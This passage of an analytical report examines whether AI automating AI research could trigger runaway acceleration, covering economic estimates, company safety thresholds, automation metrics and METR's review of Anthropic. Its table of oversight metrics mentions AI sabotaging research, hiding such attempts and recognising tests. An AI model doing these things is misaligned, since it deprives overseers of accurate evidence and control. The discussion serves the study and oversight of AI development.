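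A small correction would raise that number above the threshold. AI companies also use ideas from universities, where research inputs have probably grown more slowly. If all the relevant inputs together grew only 2.5-fold a year, the ratio would be 1.2. The output figure is at least as uncertain, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and assumed it was constant. Progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

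Forethought has used evidence of this kind to estimate probabilities. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least initially. Forethought (2025) also gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one. These odds aren't much better than even, roughly as one would expect from estimates so close to 1.

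### Whether labour can replace research compute

The growth-rate method treats research input as a single quantity that AI could multiply. In a software explosion, AI labour would multiply while the stock of chips for experiments stayed about the same, so the outcome depends on how well labour can substitute for those chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to researchers' wages. At an elasticity of 2, a laboratory will use four times as much computing per researcher. At 1, it will use twice as much, which leaves the split of its budget unchanged. At 0, it needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver per car, so the ratio doesn't change.

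The elasticity also determines how much extra labour can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. The table shows how many times larger total research effort becomes when only labour grows, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
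| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for the growth condition:

- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the familiar one. The returns ratio has to exceed 1.
- If it is exactly 1, the ratio multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1. With a share of one third, the ratio has to exceed 3.
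- If it is below 1, research compute eventually limits everything, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion unaided.

Ho and Whitfill took an elasticity of substitution of 1 as their baseline. This lowers the ratio from 0.96 to 0.32 and brings the estimates based on papers below 1. This assumption therefore matters more than all the uncertainty about inputs and outputs.

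Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from figures on staff, wages, computing prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

They tried two models. In the first, the inputs are labour and raw compute, and the elasticity is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute and a software explosion remains possible. In the second, the inputs are labour and experiments nearly as large as the training runs of the leading AI models. The elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0, and this result nearly rules out a software explosion.

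The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, while the leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. The companies shifted their budgets towards computing, as they would if it could replace researchers. But if experiments are what researchers need, the companies were spending a growing share on an input whose relative price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without it.

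Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity in the raw-compute model fell to 0.89, below the critical value. The other model has a problem with its main input. Whitfill and Wu based their figures for research compute on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of full-sized experiments a company can run, which depends on the ratio, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

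The ratio may be wrong even for 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments used the rest. Research compute would then be nine times training compute, though the two sources may define research differently.

The ceiling can also be high even if the elasticity is low. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a value equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Growth could not keep reinforcing itself forever, but the speed-up would be three times the one Ord already considers dangerous.

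Davidson later decided that even this elasticity was probably too low for a model based on raw compute. A commenter on his post argued that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has varied by several orders of magnitude. They said that if the elasticity were low, one of the two should have become a hard bottleneck, and neither did. Davidson found this fairly compelling, but less so if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a laboratory can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-sized trial. AI systems that were better than human researchers at making such predictions would ease the bottleneck as they improved.

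Compute could also limit progress if new algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large models. They describe an extreme case in which capability is training compute, T, multiplied by algorithmic quality, A, but any quality above T has no effect. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to a million adds nothing. As long as A stays below 100, the data look the same as they would if better algorithms always helped.

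### Feedback between sectors

Estimates for software alone hold the supply of chips fixed, but AI could also help design chips and earn money to buy them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors that improve one another. They find that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from technology and from higher economic output, which pays for more research, overcomes diminishing returns.

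Two sectors can pass the threshold together when neither would pass it alone. Suppose that doubling the quality of software makes software research 1.74 times as productive. The next doubling then takes longer, because it requires twice as much improvement. Suppose the same is true of chips. If doubling the quality of either one also makes research on the other 1.23 times as productive, then doubling both makes research on each 1.74 × 1.23, or about 2.14, times as productive. That is more than double, so the next doubling of each takes less time.

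In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assumed that software research was fully automated and that 5 percent of research in other sectors was automated. The model reached a singularity within six years. Ord's objection to continuous equations applies to the singularity, since a chip factory takes years to build, but not to the more general point that a little automation in other sectors can make up for weak returns in software.

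The loop through money could work even without better algorithms. More capable AI earns more, the earnings pay for more training compute, and the compute makes AI more capable. Revenue at AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but investors still fund most of the companies' spending. Political opposition can interrupt this loop. In the United States, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

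### How much a better model has to help

Most models built on the returns ratio have AI researchers that become more numerous but never more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists from universities and the AI evaluation organisation METR, therefore asked how much a more capable model adds to research. Their calculation, in a version of September 2026, multiplies three quantities:

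1. The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in software efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. They put it at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year.
2. The response of capability to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A gain of 1 percent in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, or 6.5 when expressed as an elasticity.
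3. The response of research to capability is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. They had almost no direct evidence for it.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors is greater than 1. If the first two are 1 and 6.5, the third has to be at least 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

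For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 points between a model of February 2025 and Opus 4.8. That comes to 9 percent per point. An average of 15 percent would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold. At 9 percent, every 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.56 percent, which leads to a still smaller one. As in a nuclear pile below criticality, the feedback amplifies outside gains, here by a factor of about 2.3, but can't sustain growth by itself.

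The 9 percent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a speed-up in people's tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole, which also needs compute. But 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing. If, for example, the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, those last four would have added 19 percent each, which is above the threshold.

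The return to research is just as uncertain. They set it at 1 using an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but also list several other estimates. The table shows how the required gain changes with the estimate if research inputs still grow threefold a year.

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
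| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs implies a lower return, because the same progress took more effort. The second row also shows that a return near 1 has little independent support, since Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 rests on the same assumption of roughly threefold progress.

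In a METR note of July 2026, also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They regard the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI progress had not passed the growth threshold by mid-2026, and it gives little indication of whether progress will pass it later.

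### The sceptical case

Thorstad's objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* include bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Good evidence supports the last of these. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the 2020 study by Jones and his co-authors, note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

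However, research productivity can fall even when the returns ratio is high. The study found an 18-fold increase in chip researchers, which is a little over four doublings of effort. Density doubled about 20 times in roughly four decades, so the ratio is nearly 5. If the chips had done the research themselves and nothing else had limited it, each doubling would have come faster than the last. For AI software, estimates of the ratio are too close to 1 to show whether research productivity is falling fast enough to prevent acceleration.

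Chip researchers also had increasingly expensive factories and equipment, which leads to the objection about bottlenecks. This objection is harder to answer. Besides research compute, Cunningham and colleagues list high-quality data and human judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing as possible bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if machines take over further tasks quickly enough, but past growth rates can't show that future AI systems will meet this condition.

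Time could also be a bottleneck. Jones's equation sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that an infinite number of researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits what a sudden increase in research can achieve. Ho and Whitfill think this version deals with the problem but is harder to estimate.

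Physical limits will eventually stop growth, but they don't determine whether it accelerates first. Forethought's model includes them by reducing the returns as software approaches its maximum efficiency. These limits can matter immediately if the maximum is close. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already achieves 50 percent of what the hardware allows, improving that code can at most double its speed, however many AI engineers work on it.

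Some sceptics argue instead from curves fitted to the record of AI progress, as the technologist Ramez Naam did in September 2026. One reply is that the axes may be wrong, and Ord gives an example of how much they can matter. A system's reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent over ten months. Over the same period, the average number of tasks it completes per failure reaches a singularity, rising from about 10 at the start to 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinity at the end.

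Changing the scale doesn't always make such a difference. Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues also doesn't depend on the size of a point on Epoch AI's index. If Epoch AI divided every point into two, each gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, and each point would do half as much for research. That would change the 15 percent threshold but not the product of the two effects, which determines whether the growth condition holds. The calculation would still depend on whether the index captures the abilities that AI research requires.

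### What past returns can't settle

Ord warns that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole path from the present level of capability upwards, and even perfect measurements would cover only the part that AI has already reached.

Low returns early on do not rule out a later explosion. In the earlier slowing case, where the growth exponent p is 0.7, the first ten doublings take 15 years, and anyone measuring returns during that time would find them below the threshold. If p then rose to 1.3, perhaps because machines had taken over the last human tasks, the process would reach a singularity about 17 years later.

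Fast early progress can also stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the computing cost of a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45 percent. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by just under 50 percent, and no further improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Measurements from early in the spurt would therefore greatly overestimate the later returns.

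Local estimates still have some value. Ord's warning is about growth towards a singularity, and a period of acceleration could matter a great deal even if it later ended. He accepts that measuring a growth exponent above 1 is evidence for an explosion and measuring one below 1 is evidence against it, though the evidence is limited. The evidence is even weaker near the threshold, because small differences in the exponent lead to very different futures and measurements of AI capability are rough.

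He suggests watching how the exponent changes over time, because a value of 0.8 means something different if it has been rising for several years than if it has been falling. He also recommends tracking how quickly the generation time is shrinking and how far it could fall, and thinks it may be worth requiring leading AI companies to report it. These companies already know how long they take to train a new model, so generation time would be easier to measure than intelligence.

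Companies could also supply much of the information the estimates lack. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided between people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. An easier substitute for some of this would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

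To address the dispute about compute, Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They accept that experiments won't settle everything, partly because a full-scale test needs as much compute as training a leading model. But if researchers with a tenth of the usual compute made nearly as many useful discoveries, and those discoveries still worked at larger scales, it would be much harder to argue that a shortage of research compute must stop an intelligence explosion. One commenter on their post would rather study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI systems' need for large amounts of data.

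## Writing a threshold that can be tested

Nobody has run those experiments at full scale, but AI companies still have to decide what they will do if their systems begin to speed up research. Some have set a threshold in advance. A testable threshold needs a measure, a baseline, a judge and a consequence, and the companies have chosen these quite differently.

### The lines that companies have drawn

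The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 contains two tests, and meeting either is enough. The substitution test is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The acceleration test is met if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, plausibly because AI has automated research or engineering.

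Anthropic illustrates "double" with a hypothetical normal year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Reading "double" as 18-fold growth (2 × 9) would set the threshold at only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

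The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The second comparison rules out a recovery from a slow period. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues, so a one-off doubling from good coding assistants might not qualify. This brings the policy threshold closer to a growth threshold.

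OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. The speed test for Critical concerns how long it takes to improve models by a generation, such as from o1 to o3, two of the company's reasoning models. Progress that took about 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four weeks, and the company would have to keep up that pace for several months.

| Line | What has to happen | Baseline | What follows |
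|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost | Its research scientists and engineers | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment checks, and outside review |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | The expected rate and the fastest earlier rate, both without much AI help | The same |
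| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Tighter security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical, by ability | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist | Human research scientists | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical, by speed | A new model generation takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 | The same |

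Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers machine learning research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) summarises version 3.0, from 2025, as recommending high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. This is a test of ability, but "significantly" would need a number and a starting date before an outsider could check it.

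Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, approve each risk report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

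OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in what they promise to do at a threshold than in how they test for it. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, and then only until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It argues that a company that stopped alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

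OpenAI's promise is worded more firmly, but the company can end the halt by specifying its own safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't define which safeguards would be sufficient. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5. The wording may also change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was rewriting it after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for hacking, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

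### Ability, speed and early warning

A test of ability can provide a warning before research speeds up, but it doesn't predict the pace well, since a shortage of chips might still slow a model that matched every researcher. A test of speed measures the acceleration directly, but only once it is under way. If OpenAI took "several months" to mean 16 weeks, it would build four generations of models, about a year and a half of progress at the 2024 pace, before it met the speed test for its Critical threshold. Anthropic can act sooner because its test covers acceleration that it expects, though that expectation is easier to dispute than a measurement would be.

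The amount of work AI does is another, separate quantity. OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers put in, according to the company's figures in Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). This doesn't mean that its models improve four times as fast.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where she also argues that Anthropic has already crossed its line. Her reasoning works as follows with the numbers from Anthropic's example:

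1. Twice the normal progress means 81-fold growth in effective compute. If training compute still grows threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold. That is three years' normal gains in one year.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute stays on its usual path, tripling the pace of efficiency gains takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising.

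Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour for the second step and guesses about ten times after the third. A threshold of twice the research labour would therefore be far easier to cross than one of twice the progress. If OpenAI's High threshold amounts to doubling research labour, the same calculation, without the third step, implies that overall progress would speed up by only about a fifth.

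That makes High a reasonable early warning, provided that the company acts when it crosses that threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold because safety research and security take time to build up and need to be well advanced before the company reaches Critical. Anthropic has no lower threshold for automated research, though it acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

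A company could also limit how capable AI becomes, however quickly it gets there. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit that several companies share would require a common scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies could compare models on the same text, but they would still have to decide what perplexity corresponds to a dangerous ability.

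### Fourteen ways to track automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers. The metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress and whether people can still oversee the work. Each metric has weaknesses, so they recommend using several together.

| Metric | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Real research is longer and less clearly defined |
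| Scores of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | It doesn't show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Tests for deception, sabotage and other misaligned behaviour | Models may recognise that they are in a test |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Better algorithms are only one possible cause |
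| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Estimates are subjective |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff may play it down |
| How researchers divide their time | Company priorities also change this |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Reviewers may miss them |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | AI may hide them |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
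| Division of compute between uses | Customer demand also affects it |
| Compute's share of research spending | Chip prices and larger training runs also affect it |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

The fall in the compute needed to reach a given score comes closest to measuring progress. If reaching a score takes half the compute it took a year ago, efficiency has doubled. But the compute needed to score 50 percent on a test could fall every year while the best score stays at 75 percent.

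Comparing two metrics can rule out some false readings. A growing company uses more compute for everything, so a rise in the compute that runs its own research agents is weak evidence of automation. If that compute grows much faster than the compute that serves customers, automation is a more likely explanation.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the metrics lag behind events. The metrics could also miss the most important change, because they would barely move when machines take over the last human task, such as choosing research directions. As in the earlier 100-day project, that step may bring the largest speed-up. The number of researchers is especially hard to interpret, because human work can become more valuable until AI takes over the last of it, and companies may keep hiring until then.

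Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation. Outside evaluators can help, but readers may still have to take their conclusions on trust. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

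### How a scale can create or hide a threshold

The choice of scale can produce a threshold where nothing has changed. In chess, which Ord used as an example, every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. If programs' ratings rise by 50 points a year, and rapid progress is defined as a yearly gain twice as large as at the start, the programs never reach the threshold when the gain is measured in Elo points. The same programs reach it after about two and a half years when the gain is measured in odds.

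A scale with a ceiling has the opposite effect. If the odds of answering a test question correctly start even and rise tenfold every year, the score goes from 50 percent to 91, then 99, then 99.9. Progress seems to slow almost to a stop, and even a large acceleration would be hard to see near the top.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Benchmark scores can usually rank models, but they don't show how far apart the models are. If so, "twice as fast" has no meaning until someone names a measure. Effective compute is a partial answer because a doubling is always defined the same way, but one doubling might still add much more to a model's usefulness than the next.

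The choice of tasks also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models have no access to outside tools. Models are easier to train on programming and mathematics because software can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out acceleration.

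### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems by using a familiar unit, the time people take to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks and measures how often models succeed at the same ones.

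But measuring in hours of human work can also exaggerate a change. Like the number of tasks completed per failure in Ord's earlier example, a time horizon can go to infinity when reliability only rises to 100 percent. The table shows how long a task a model can complete half the time if it has a fixed chance of getting through each hour's worth of the task without a fatal mistake.

| Chance of getting through each hour | 50 percent time horizon |
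|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

A model with an infinite horizon would never fail on tasks of this kind, but it would not be infinitely intelligent and might still be unable to do other kinds of work. Anyone who saw the horizon rise sharply would need to check whether a small gain in reliability explained it.

Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on the required success rate. In March 2026, Cotra put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In the same month, Chan and colleagues put the 80 percent horizon of the most advanced model at 1 hour and 10 minutes. A threshold of "a full day's work" would have been met at a 50 percent success rate but not at 80 percent.

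The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test had few tasks that long, and researchers had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. The model also succeeded at so many tasks that the test could no longer distinguish well between strong models.

METR released a new version in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

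The update added much longer tasks, again with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks are closer to choosing a research direction than ordinary programming is, so a long time horizon on checkable work is weak evidence that AI can take over the last parts of research that humans do. Such tasks are also harder to score, since METR's staff had to judge the new tests themselves.

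The horizon is more reliable for measuring growth than for measuring a level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress, so a company could be wrong by that much in either direction about when it crossed a fixed line. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, a bias ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

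A threshold based on growth still depends on the baseline. Cotra wrote in March that horizons on software tasks had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year, is nearly twice that pace. But Faisal puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at about four months, which makes the increase in pace only about 11 percent. A threshold of twice the earlier pace would therefore be nearly met on Cotra's baseline but far from met on Faisal's.

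Researchers could instead measure how much faster people work with AI, but this is getting harder too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run several agents on different tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

### A worked example

Suppose a company whose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year writes this rule:

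> The company crosses the line if the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a private set of research tasks falls by at least a factor of three within six months, and an outside evaluator with full access judges that AI did most of the work behind the extra gain. The company will then not start a larger training run until the evaluator publishes its findings.

A threefold gain in six months is twice the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. The company could add an early warning at one and a half times the normal pace, which is about a 2.3-fold gain over the same period. It checks every three months and uses small training runs because full-sized ones are expensive.

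The company could cross the threshold unnoticed if new algorithms helped mainly in large runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times as much compute. The company's small tests might therefore show a twofold gain in six months, below even the early-warning level, while its full-sized models had gained fourfold.

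It could also cross the line just after a check. Suppose AI takes over the last human task the next day and research becomes six times as fast. The company's figure for AI's share of the work hardly changes, since AI was already doing nearly all of it. The next check reveals the acceleration, but by then the company has made 18 months of progress in three months.

If some of the private tasks leaked into the training data, the test could give a false alarm. New models would reach the fixed score with much less compute, even though research was no faster than before. The evaluator's judgement might not prevent this mistake, because if AI agents had assembled the training data, they would have done most of the work behind the apparent gain.

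The company can reduce all three risks, though doing so has drawbacks. An occasional full-sized test would catch gains that small runs miss, but it would use compute that researchers want for other work. The company could call in the evaluator whenever it first lets AI choose research directions or start training runs without approval, which might give warning before the pace changes. Using new tasks for every check would limit the damage from leaks, but someone would have to show they were exactly as hard as the old ones. If they were slightly easier, the company would again seem to have sped up.

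## What measurements of AI-driven acceleration found

In 2026 Anthropic ran something like this imaginary test on itself. Its policy sets a threshold at twice the normal pace, and from August the company let METR examine how fast its models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that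 METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at "well-specified" tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if software or a language model can grade the result. The estimate comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so "twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

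| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A speed-up of 1.9 times would mean that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one, while 1.1 times would mean about 13 months of progress in 12, too little to call an explosion. The main confidence interval excludes a speed-up that small, but some of the other analyses don't.

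METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the models already score near the top.

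The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. If 80 percent is right and Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be roughly 1.2 times the old one.

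People were still doing essential parts of the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. If METR is right about the pace, AI can speed up research considerably before it reaches the capability threshold of matching human experts.

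### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers move faster.

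The redactions affect the estimate of AI's contribution more than the estimate of the pace. Readers can see the pace on the index and the range of alternative results, but they have to trust METR's judgement for the 80 percent. Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR's own team also disagreed about some of it.

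METR disclosed other problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That gives it a reason to be lenient, which makes its open complaint about the redactions more credible.

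### Anthropic's own risk reports

Earlier in the year, METR had agreed with the conclusion of an Anthropic risk report but found the evidence inadequate. The report, from February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

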